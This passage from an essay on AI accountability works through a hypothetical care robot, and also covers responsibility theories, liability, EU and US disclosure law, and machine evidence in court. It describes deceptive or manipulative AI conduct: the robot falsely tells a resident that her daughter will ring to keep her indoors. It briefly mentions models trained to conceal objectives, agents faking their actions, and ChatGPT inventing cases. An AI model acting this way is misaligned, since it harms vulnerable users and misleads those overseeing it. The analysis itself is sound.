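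The problem is how the robot selects its answer, so the network that estimates which remarks keep residents indoors should not help write answers about those remarks. In the robot with the explicit log, a separate program can write them. A robot that runs entirely on one language model has no separate program, so the home would do better to have a person write in advance the sentences about the robot's aim and the staff time.

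Answers should also be short, because much of the AI's persuasive power came from the number of claims it made. They should mention the alternative too. Salvi and colleagues found that the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. For Mrs Adler, the alternative might be a walk at five, when a carer is free. An answer that leaves this out could keep her indoors even if nothing in it is false or emotional.

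### When nobody gave the machine the goal

Suppose Mr Hale turns the setting off, leaving the robot with only the instruction to be pleasant company. But every month its maker retrains it on records from all the homes that use it, with a score that rises when residents call staff less often in the evening. The robot therefore learns to make more of the remarks that keep people in their chairs. If Mrs Adler asks what it is trying to achieve, it replies that it is keeping her company, which is consistent with its instruction. Neither that answer nor a card quoting the instruction would reveal that the robot's training rewards it for reducing calls to staff.

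In the 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. They then used it to pick the best of at least twelve replies drafted by another model. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly that of a much larger commercial one. The drafting models also had instructions to persuade. Reading those instructions would have revealed their goal, but not the selection process that produced the extra persuasion.

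A machine that persuades people should therefore have to reveal both its instructions and what its training rewarded. The robot probably can't discover what was rewarded by examining itself, but its maker knows how it scored the robot in training. The maker could give the robot a sentence to pass on, such as "My training rewards me when residents call staff less often in the evening."

This duty could easily become too broad. Many chatbots learn from people's approval, which rewards some persuasion, and if they all carried the same notice, people would stop reading it. A better rule would require disclosure only when the machine's score depends on what listeners do outside the conversation, such as staying in, buying or donating, and someone else gains from what they do. The care robot meets both conditions, while a chatbot that learns only from whether people liked its answers does not.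 A score based on how long people keep talking is a borderline case, since the company may profit from their attention.

The maker may also be mistaken about what it is rewarding. It might have chosen evening calls as a measure of contentment, assuming that contented residents need less help. But the robot's score falls each time Mrs Adler asks a carer to walk with her, however much she enjoys the garden. The disclosure should name what the maker actually measured, because she would learn far more from "fewer evening calls to staff" than from "resident wellbeing".

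## Who bears the consequences once a robot has answered?

Suppose one evening in December no carer is free, and the robot tells Mrs Adler that her daughter will ring soon. She hurries to her room to take the call, trips on a rug and breaks her wrist. Her daughter does not ring. When Mrs Adler asks the robot why it said that, it answers truthfully, "I said it to keep you indoors. It was the remark most likely to work, and I had no record that your daughter would ring today."

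Even after an answer as good as this, somebody still has to pay for her treatment, apologise to her and make sure it doesn't happen again. The robot's frankness might make it easier for the people responsible to avoid these duties, since the home could tell her family that the robot has explained everything and the matter is closed.

### The robot as a shield

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long warned against this. In a 2010 paper with the deliberately harsh title *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people own robots completely and determine what they do, so treating robots as human leads to bad decisions about who is responsible. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, develops the point roughly as follows:

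- People control whether a robot comes into existence and how it works.
- That control makes them responsible for it.
- So if they assign responsibility to the robot for doing what they designed it to do, they are disowning their own design.

Bryson asks why robots should be treated any differently from dogs or cars. If a man's dog or car kills a child, nobody accuses him of murder, but he may well be guilty of negligence or manslaughter because he lost control of it.

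Bryson would not excuse the robot's makers on the grounds that it taught itself to mention the daughter. Designers may not know what each part of a trained network means, but she thinks that understanding the principles by which it learns is enough to hold them responsible. That seems right in Mrs Adler's case. The designers built a network to find remarks that keep residents indoors, and even if nobody could have foreseen the rug, they could have foreseen that some of those remarks would be untrue.

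None of this counts against questioning robots. Bryson supports the British principle of transparency. She would call a machine's action its own only if its makers had obscured its decisions so thoroughly that people could no longer predict them and had to rely on sanctions instead. A good explanation makes a robot easier to predict, so her view implies that a robot which explains itself well is a poorer candidate for responsibility.

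The public, by contrast, may see a machine as more blameworthy when it explains its decisions, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) suspect in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they treat blame as a response to the reasons on which someone acted, and a system that explains its decisions appears to offer such reasons. People may then assume that it acted intentionally or could have done better, and earlier research links both impressions to blame.

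Lima and colleagues also think explanations can shift blame onto the people a system affects. Some explanations describe what would have changed the outcome, such as offering more collateral for a loan. This seems to put the applicant in control, although she may have no more collateral. Mrs Adler's robot could do the same by adding, "If you had asked whether the call was certain, I would have told you it wasn't." That might be true, but it makes the accident sound like her mistake. Designers decide what an explanation contains, so they can direct attention to the machine or the victim. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a dubious decision.

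They based this on studies of related questions and did no experiment of their own. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later tested the idea in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants. An AI system's ability to explain itself did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. The researchers also suggest that people may blame a machine to show commitment to a shared norm without blaming its developers any less.

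This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But the participants were judging systems they had read about, so the result may not hold when a robot with a face and a voice gives the explanation in person. Lopez-Mobilia's study gives a slight reason for concern, because children who attributed more thought to the robot blamed the adult controlling it less.

But a robot can shield its makers without changing anyone's mind about who is to blame. This happens if Mrs Adler's family hear the robot's full explanation and then don't know whom to ask next, or assume there is nobody.

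### Keeping people answerable

The idea that someone can owe an answer without being at fault, which Baum and colleagues apply to the research group's software secretary, has its fullest defence in the work of one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, begins with an example from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck, having taken every reasonable care. Kiener thinks the driver must still answer to the child's parents, because he meets two conditions:

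- He caused the harm.
- He already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, as every driver does.

He may only be able to answer that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to hear this from him even if they already know it.

Shoemaker disagrees, since the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. The driver doesn't endorse what happened, and he has no reason to drive differently in future. Kiener replies with the legal philosopher John Gardner's observation that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who should have taken his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, so now that he has hit a child, the next best thing is to acknowledge it and assure the parents that he took care. If he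 dismissed the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but says the argument is not conclusive.

After the robot has answered, Mrs Adler knows what happened, but the people whose job was to keep her safe still have not acknowledged their part in it. If Mr Hale tells her only that the robot has already explained everything, he is behaving like a driver who shrugs.

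With AI, many people may meet Kiener's two conditions at once. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when the road looks clear and sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone, and neither Carol nor Dan was at fault. Kiener holds that both must still answer for the crash. After Mrs Adler's fall, the same might apply to the engineer who built the network, Mr Hale, and whoever drew up that evening's rota.

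Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces "responsibility abundance", the opposite of the responsibility gap that others fear. He presents this as a dilemma, because it is impractical to make everybody answer but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. One way out is for somebody to take responsibility by declaring, even after the event, that others may hold her answerable. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener can now reply that the person was already answerable, and that her declaration allows others to single her out without injustice.

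The dilemma may be less serious than he suggests. He accepts that some people contribute more to a harm than others, and that it may be right to approach those who contribute more first. Mrs Adler would have a reason to start with Mr Hale, because he turned on the setting.

A bigger limitation is that answering doesn't compensate anyone for harm. In law, someone under strict liability has to pay even if he was careful. Under Kiener's strict answerability, he can avoid both blame and payment by showing that he took care. If everyone involved showed this, Mrs Adler could get a good explanation from each of them and still have to pay for her own treatment.

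Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, want somebody to accept the consequences before anything goes wrong. Whoever activates an autonomous robot would first have to declare publicly that she will answer for whatever it does. They call this a "blank check". They first proposed it in 2015 for military robots, where a person of high military or political standing would give the promise. They defend it by comparing ways of deciding who should answer:

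| | Before any harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The person volunteers** | Blank check | Martyr |
| **Others choose the person** | Framing | Scapegoat |

Champagne and Tonkens reject framing and scapegoating because the person blamed never agreed to it and is chosen arbitrarily. A martyr agrees, but she has no real connection with the harm, and perhaps nobody will volunteer. By then it is too late to prevent the harm. With a blank check, the robot stays off until somebody agrees to take responsibility for it, and that person has a strong incentive to keep testing it first. Some useful robots might never be used. Champagne and Tonkens accept this drawback and suggest that less autonomous machines could provide most of the same benefits.

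They also disagree with Kiener about blame. He thinks that a declaration can make a person answerable but can't make a faultless person blameworthy. They argue that the robot would have done nothing without that person's promise, and that she knew it might do harm. But one of their comparisons, between vouching for a robot and guaranteeing a grown child's mortgage, supports Kiener. If the child stops paying, the parents owe the bank money, but no one thinks they have done wrong. A blank check could likewise oblige somebody to pay for Mrs Adler's treatment without making that person guilty, which is what strict answerability leaves out.

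It also matters who makes the promise. In a care home, the person who switches on the robot may be a night carer who fears for her job and couldn't afford to pay for a broken wrist. Champagne and Tonkens insist that the promise be voluntary. The promise should come from the home or the maker, which profit from the robot and can insure themselves. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal also covers only machines so autonomous that nobody can trace a particular act to a particular person. Mr Hale turned on a setting in the care robot, so the home doesn't need a blank check to explain his part.

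In many organisations, someone is responsible for a system, but the people it affects can't reach them. *Responsible Agency Through Answerability* (Hatherall et al., 2023) draws on interviews and focus groups in health, finance and government from the University of Edinburgh's Making Systems Answer project. It describes structural gaps within organisations that keep those responsible for a system from answering to the vulnerable people it affects. The researchers' prototype is a dialogue agent meant to help bridge those gaps. In the care home, such a program might explain what the log shows, then pass Mrs Adler's remaining questions to Mr Hale for him to answer.

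### Punishing the machine

Some writers think explanations and acknowledgements are not enough. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) uses a definition close to Bovens's but insists that the forum must have the power to impose sanctions: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." His model is Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed 25 elected barons to question the English king and use force if he refused to put things right. Kun sees sanctions as a way to improve future behaviour, and in his examples they mostly fall on the companies that develop and run AI.

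One could also direct them at the robot itself. The measures people might take against it serve different purposes:

| Measure | In the care home | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The home switches the robot off for good | Preventing further harm |
| Retraining | The maker changes which remarks it has learned to use | Reform |
| Loss of permissions | The robot may no longer mention relatives | Preventing one kind of harm |
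| Forfeited assets | A fund in the robot's name pays for the treatment | Compensation |

None of these is retribution, because retribution requires the offender to suffer and a robot feels nothing. Champagne and Tonkens recall that in 1386 the authorities in Falaise, France, dressed a pig that had harmed infants in a new suit of men's clothes and publicly hanged it. Such a ceremony may express a community's values and give people an outlet for their anger, but they call it strange to say that justice was done, especially if the pig's owner went free.

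A robot can be deterred, in a sense. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to put more effort into a task if it may face sanctions for failing. A maker could build the robot to try to keep its permissions, so that it avoided remarks that might lead to losing one. But it would be simpler for the maker to forbid those remarks.

Sanctions could also make the robot's answers less honest. If it learns that it loses permissions whenever it admits to misleading a resident, it may stop admitting it. Joglekar and colleagues guarded against this when they trained a model to confess, by ensuring that nothing it admitted reduced its reward for the main task. A care home should likewise correct the robot for what it did to Mrs Adler, not for telling her about it.

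Shutting down one robot achieves little if the same model is talking to residents in a thousand other homes. Only the maker can change every copy, so even a measure aimed at the robots themselves has to go through a human organisation.

Sanctions are only one of four remedies that Cranefield and Oren take from research on public services. The others are fixing the failure, compensating those it harmed and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. In their earthquake story, the operator questions the late supply robot and then, worried about unmapped hazards, orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpones their maintenance. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never consulted a technician about the likely effects. The remedy is a new rule requiring such consultation.

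The story is fictional, so it can't show that real organisations would behave this well. But in the story the supervisor can question the operator as well as the machines, so the operator can't use the machines' answers to avoid responsibility. The care home's owners would need the same power to question Mr Hale.

### Electronic persons

A robot can hold a fund in its own name only if the law lets it own things, which normally requires legal personhood. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea didn't depend on robots having minds, since companies are legal persons without having minds.

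In 2018 more than 150 experts opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They argued that the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing kind of legal status would suit them. In their view, a status modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, and one modelled on that of companies or trusts would not fit because those have people who direct them. The Parliament changed course in 2020, recommending that any new liability rules start from the principle that AI systems have no legal personality.

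Making the robot a person is also a weak way to compensate victims, because a robot has only the money that people give it. If the maker puts €5,000 into the fund and Mrs Adler's treatment costs €20,000, the robot's personhood mainly protects the maker. Compulsory insurance could pay her in full without making the robot a person.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Google DeepMind researchers, revives the idea in a more flexible form. Leibo and colleagues see no point in asking what a person really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A machine could then face sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone first deciding whether it is conscious.

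Leibo and colleagues' best example comes from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship. If the owners don't appear and satisfy the claim, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay for the damage. The rule exists because the owners may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, not because anyone thinks the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be no one to sue, so they suggest that a court might seize its money or "arrest" its software.

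That is a good argument for dealing with ownerless agents, because they have no owners to shield, but the care robot's owner and maker are both easy to find. Even with ships, the threat of seizure works largely because owners don't want to lose a valuable ship. Champagne and Tonkens similarly argue that people accept fining companies because human beings eventually feel the loss. Seizing an ownerless agent's money could compensate a victim, but it might not deter anyone. And a program, unlike a ship, can leave a copy of itself elsewhere.

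Leibo and colleagues also give an opposite example, the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017. Its status recognises the river as an ancestor to whom the local Māori people owe care. Personhood can therefore give people duties towards a thing, as well as letting others sue it. A legislature that wanted only a fund for injured residents would have to make clear that it was not also giving robots rights.

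### Are computers easier to hold to account than people?

So far, a machine's inability to suffer has made it seem harder to hold to account than a person. But Sal Khan, founder of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, says in a passage Kun quotes that AI that evaluates students' work "can be auditable and accountable in ways that human[s] ... often aren't." Few people check how fairly a teacher marks, but an auditor could test a marking program by submitting the same essay a thousand times under different names.

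Kun describes a case that supports part of this claim. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. They asked, among other things, whether its models had been trained on demographic data and whether the company properly tested them against a rule used in American employment law, that every group's hiring rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The company passed, with some qualifications. It would be hard to examine a human recruiter so thoroughly.

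But pymetrics chose to cooperate, and the auditors had agreed to give it 30 days to address any problems before they published their findings. The Houston school district used a program that rated teachers by their students' progress in standardised tests, and it used the ratings to decide on dismissals and pay. Nobody outside the company selling the program could examine it, so neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it arrived at the ratings. The teachers won in court about ten years after the district introduced the program, and the district then stopped using it.

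Khan is right that machines can be easier to examine than people, if someone can make their owners allow it. Being accountable also means facing consequences, and in Houston the teachers faced them while the program's workings stayed secret.

### A duty without a new legal person

As we saw when combining Coeckelbergh's and Tigard's views, the duty to answer can belong to the people who use a robot, so the law can impose it without making robots legal persons. Suppose the law requires every lift to have a working alarm. If the alarm fails, the building's owner has broken the law, but nobody thinks the lift owed the trapped passenger anything. Similarly, the law could require the home to use only robots that answer questions about how they influence residents, and penalise the home or the maker if a robot fails to answer or answers falsely.

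Something can also bear consequences without answering questions, as when a court sells an arrested ship. Kun mentions the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who thinks the only sanction that belongs to accountability itself is one for failing to give an adequate account. If Lindberg is right, penalizing the home for a robot's bad answers would make the home accountable for them, and compensation for Mrs Adler's wrist would be a separate matter.

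By itself, such a duty might still displace human liability. A home that has bought an expensive talking robot could claim that it has done all the law requires. The rule should state that a robot's answer never relieves anyone else of the duty to answer or to pay. The robot should have no power to accept blame on the home's behalf, settle a claim, or tell an injured resident that she was at fault. Lima and colleagues recommend testing explanations on the people who will receive them. In such a test, the maker could let residents hear the robot's account of an accident and ask whom they would hold responsible. If they mostly named the robot or themselves, the maker could rewrite the robot's answers.

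Before anyone switches the robot on, the home should also name a company with enough money or insurance to pay for injuries the robot helps to cause. The company's commitment would be open-ended but would cover only compensation.

But honest answers can cost a robot's owner money. When the robot tells Mrs Adler that it had no record of a call, it comes close to admitting that the home misled her. If she could get compensation only by proving carelessness, candid robots would cost their owners more than vague ones, and makers would have good reason to build vague ones. The company should therefore have to pay even if nobody was careless. A vague answer would then save it money only by hiding that the robot had played any part in the accident. To prevent that, the law could presume that the robot had played a part whenever its records for that evening were missing.

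Under these rules, Mrs Adler would not have to prove carelessness to get her treatment paid for, and Mr Hale would still have to tell her himself why he turned the setting on.

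## What does the law require, and can courts question a robot?

No legislature has adopted rules like these. Existing laws mostly require someone to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and Mrs Adler already knew she was. A few also entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions.

### Telling people it is a machine

If the care home is in the European Union, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to the "provider" of any AI system that interacts directly with people, usually its maker. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A plastic robot might fall under that exception, although under the Act's preamble, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Article 50(1) does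 not require anyone to disclose the robot's aims or what it knows about Mrs Adler, or to answer follow-up questions.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Omnibus, which postponed many of the Act's other duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus left the general date for Article 50 unchanged. It gave certain existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with one part of the article on AI-generated content.

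Article 5 of the Act offers stronger protection against persuasion. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation or deception, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An afternoon indoors hardly counts as significant harm, though a broken wrist could. Even then, Mrs Adler would have to show what the robot was doing when it mentioned her daughter, which is hard without some way to discover hidden manipulation.

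California has two relevant laws. Its bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under this law. The law would not apply to the care robot, because it speaks to Mrs Adler in person and isn't trying to sell her anything or influence her vote.

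The state's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, fits better. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. If a reasonable user would mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must give clear notice that it is not. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must by default repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law does not require operators to reveal what the chatbot is trying to get its users to do.

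China's rules on human-like AI services have applied since 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to remind users that they were dealing with AI and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also forbade providers to use algorithmic manipulation or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, or to offer services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. That comes close to the worry about Mrs Adler, though her robot talks about her daughter and does not pretend to be her. Like the European ban on manipulation, the draft limited what a machine may do to people but gave them no right to ask it what it was doing.

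In the US state of Utah, a 2025 law requires suppliers of mental-health chatbots to make the chatbots disclose that they are AI, both at set times and whenever a user asks. The duty belongs to the supplier, but only the chatbot can fulfil it during a conversation. The earlier comparison with a lift alarm described the same arrangement, but the Utah law limits it to a single question.

### Explaining a decision

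Article 86 of the AI Act goes beyond disclosure and gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation must tell her clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

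In practice, people probably cannot rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 until December 2027. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide from before the Omnibus, gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026. The amended *Article 113*, which contains the Act's timetable, keeps that as the general date but postpones the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review notes that the delay covers AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The right therefore seems to exist already, but the category of systems it depends on does not yet have legal effect.

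Even then, it would not help Mrs Adler much. The Act's list of relevant high-risk uses does not include persuading residents to stay indoors, and the home would say it made no decision about her, because she chose to sit down.

European data protection law may help her more. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, and to know what it uses the data for. Mrs Adler therefore has a claim to an answer to one of her four questions, "What do you know about me?", though from the home rather than the robot. The home normally has a month to reply. Its reply should include the record of her daughter's calls, and arguably also the robot's estimate of how Mrs Adler reacts when it mentions them.

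The same article requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. She wanted to know how the firm had reached that result.

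The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not readily understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the firm believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her interests against the firm's.

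The word "actually" excludes an explanation that is merely plausible. The court's suggestion resembles the engineer's test of setting the daughter's calls to zero.

The ruling concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Refusing credit can qualify, but a remark that keeps someone at home for an afternoon probably doesn't, unless it leads to something like the broken wrist. If the explanation leaves the person puzzled, she may send the firm another request, but the firm can refuse excessive or repetitive requests and may take another month to answer each one it accepts.

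| Law | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they must reveal | Must anyone answer a follow-up question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | People who interact with the system | That it is AI | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system | People whom its decision significantly affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
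| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation controlling the data | The person the data concern | The data, their purposes and the logic of certain automated decisions | Only through a further request |
| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | People in California who meet it online | That it is a bot, as a protection from liability | No |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Operator | Users it might mislead, and known minors | That it is not human | No |
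| China's rules, as drafted in December 2025 | Provider | Users | That it is AI | No |
| Utah's law on mental-health chatbots | Supplier | Users in Utah | That it is AI | Yes, if the question is whether it is AI |

None of these laws places a duty to answer on the machine itself, because it has no legal personhood. Utah's law ensures that the machine gives an answer, but Mrs Adler would learn from it only what she could see by looking at the robot.

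### When only the robot was there

After an accident, investigators may question a robot, and it may be the only witness. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, an Oxford-led paper by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, discusses an older person found unconscious at home beside a personal care robot that is behaving erratically. It also describes the "Molly problem", in which a self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a young girl and nobody sees it happen. In a survey about the Molly problem, 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall the details of a collision.

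A robot cannot testify, because it is neither a human being nor a legal person. Salvini and colleagues think a court might still accept its account as evidence, as another way of presenting its stored data. The account only does that if it is faithful to the data, and they acknowledge that it may not be. They want investigators always to have access to the raw data, and they compare the robot's account with an aircraft's flight recorder, which supplies evidence that investigators use to establish why the aircraft crashed.

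They also worry about what they call function creep, when a court uses information from a device that wasn't designed for legal purposes. A carmaker might set a drowsiness alarm to go off at the first sign of tiredness to reduce its liability. That may be sensible on the road, but in court the alarm could make an alert driver look drowsy. A care robot's maker could have a similar reason to build a robot that readily mentions what residents and staff did wrong.

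Suppose the robot reports that a night carer was asleep in the staff room when Mrs Adler fell, and prosecutors charge the carer with neglect. The carer would need an expert on that particular model, which is expensive, and might also need help from the manufacturer. But the manufacturer may be trying to avoid blame for the same accident. Judges may not know enough about AI to spot errors in the robot's report, and people tend to trust machines too much. Andrea Roth warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that such evidence can appear more reliable than it is, because it looks objective and its errors are hidden.

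English law makes this worse because courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. In the Post Office scandal, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people who ran local branches because a faulty accounting system had reported shortfalls. Most of them couldn't show what was wrong with the system.

A robot that can give evidence about an accident must have been recording before it happened. Salvini and colleagues ask whether robots should also alert the authorities to crimes or dangerous behaviour, as we might expect a human bystander to do. They do not settle whether that would make people feel safer or more closely watched. Mrs Adler might reasonably want her robot to be able to explain its own remarks without wanting it to be able to testify about her visitors.

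### People who saw the robot

A robot's appearance can also affect what human witnesses report. Accident investigators interviewed for a related research project said that people compare social robots with living things, and might describe one as shy or as behaving oddly. People rarely describe other machines this way. Salvini and colleagues write that it would be surprising to hear a flight crew call the flight control system "a bit aggressive".

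Suppose another resident saw the robot in the corridor on the evening of the accident and says, "It was trying to stop her going out." That is an interpretation, and an investigator needs to know what she saw. The robot may have rolled into the doorway or only turned its head. The resident may be right about its goal, but she probably inferred it from a face designed to look expressive. If she has heard that the robot once frightened a neighbour, she may also remember its movements as more threatening than they were. Maier and colleagues' experiment, in which invented stories changed how people saw photographs of robots, gives some reason to expect this.

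These impressions can also be part of what happened. A witness might say, "I stepped back because the robot didn't want me there." Even if the robot wanted nothing, her belief explains why she moved, and an investigator who deleted every mention of the robot's wishes from her statement would lose that explanation. It would be better to record separately what the robot did, what she thought it meant and what she did next.

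Witnesses may not know whether they saw a very lifelike robot or a person. Salvini and colleagues cite research by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro in which people who saw an android for about two seconds could not tell it was a robot. Small movements made its face seem alive. A witness might see somebody hurrying out of a room for about as long. NAO, with its plastic shell, is unlikely to cause this confusion, but more lifelike robots could, which gives investigators a reason to want robots to be recognisable from across a room. A spoken notice at the start of a conversation does not achieve this.

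### Oaths, perjury and cross-examination

Courts have several ways to make human witnesses more reliable. A witness swears or affirms that she will tell the truth and may go to prison for lying. She also has to answer the other side's questions while the judge or jury watches her. A robot could recite the oath, but it would not be promising anything, and it cannot go to prison.

It is less clear whether a lawyer could cross-examine Mrs Adler's robot. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer whose letter appears in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), argues that machine opinions can't be cross-examined because a lawyer cannot ask the machine which data it gave priority or what alternatives it rejected. That is true of a program that only prints a match between two faces, but Mrs Adler's robot would answer both questions immediately. However, its answers might be invented,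 and the risk of being caught would not deter it. The model may also have changed since the accident, in which case the lawyer would be questioning a different version from the one that spoke to Mrs Adler.

American law mostly avoids these questions by not treating machines as witnesses. The hearsay rule generally stops a party from proving a fact with a person's out-of-court statement, because the other side cannot cross-examine that person. It applies only to statements made by people. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) begins with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom border officers arrested near the Mexican border. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had entered coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a digital tack on the map just north of the border.

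Lizarraga-Tirado argued that the tack was hearsay. The appeal court agreed that the tack made a "clear assertion" and that it would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it by hand. But because a machine had placed it, the court treated it more like physical evidence. Prosecutors needed only to show that the tack was what they said it was, or the judge could accept the program's accuracy as common knowledge.

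Roth thinks this misses what such evidence has in common with testimony. Human witnesses can mislead a jury through insincerity, ambiguity, poor memory or mistaken perception, and machines pose similar risks, which she calls "black box dangers". A machine's design may lead it to produce false statements, its output may be unclear, or it may analyse events wrongly. She doesn't think questioning the programmer or operator solves this, because that person is not the only source of the claim. A technician may do little more in court than read out the machine's output.

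Roth wrote in 2017 that a machine has no character for dishonesty. That is harder to say of the models in recent audits, which trainers had taught to conceal an objective, or of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, some of which faked their own actions. Her category of falsehood by design would cover a model that someone had trained to conceal. It fits less well when a model learns to conceal during training without anyone intending it, although she does include machine learning among the causes of false output.

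### Testing a machine instead of swearing it in

Roth proposes ways to give juries the information they need to judge a machine's credibility. She does not want a version of the hearsay rule that would exclude evidence from risky machines. Courts began to use machine evidence partly because human witnesses are unreliable, and the hearsay rule already excludes a lot of relevant evidence.

Some of her safeguards apply before anything goes wrong. Lawmakers could require tests of the software, or have people with opposing interests help design it. For the care robot, representatives of residents and of staff might help decide what its accident reports should cover. Otherwise, the maker alone would decide whether a report includes the number of carers on duty.

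Other safeguards apply before a trial. The night carer's lawyers could get access to the robot's software and test it with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to a human expert. For example, they could change the carer's location in the data from the staff room to a dark corridor and see whether the robot still reports that she was asleep. They could also obtain the robot's earlier reports and, if they really needed it, its source code. If the robot had reported her asleep on a night when she was off sick, the jury should hear about it.

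At trial, the judge could apply the reliability standards that already govern expert methods, warn the jury about the machine's weaknesses, or require other evidence to confirm its claim. Roth also argues that a machine can be a "witness" under the US Constitution's Sixth Amendment, which gives people accused of crimes the right to confront the witnesses against them. For a machine, she would make this a right to challenge its credibility effectively rather than to face it in court. Welton (2024), in the *Stanford Law Review*, likewise rejects judges' objection that confronting machines is impossible or impractical.

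The law already relies on other sources that nobody can question. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* points to information from animals and statements by people who never come to court. A lawyer can still ask how often a sniffer dog has given false alerts. If a robot's maker published its test results, lawyers could check the robot's record in a similar way, which seems more useful than questioning the robot in court.

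### What courts have done so far

Some people have already questioned AI systems about themselves and shown the answers to a court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer had used ChatGPT for legal research, and it had invented several court decisions. Before relying on them, he asked ChatGPT whether one was real, and it answered yes. He put all his follow-up questions to ChatGPT too, asking for its source and then whether the other cases were fake. It answered that they were also real and could be found in legal databases. He later gave the court screenshots of this exchange to show that he had acted in good faith, and the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

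A New York judge questioned an AI system in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust. An expert witness had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge entered one investment question into Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. When he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, Copilot replied that experts should always verify them.

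The judge cited this reply as a reason for caution. But Copilot may have been trained to recommend experts however accurate its arithmetic is, so the reply shows no more about its reliability than a claim to be accurate would have. The three different answers were much better evidence that its arithmetic was unreliable.

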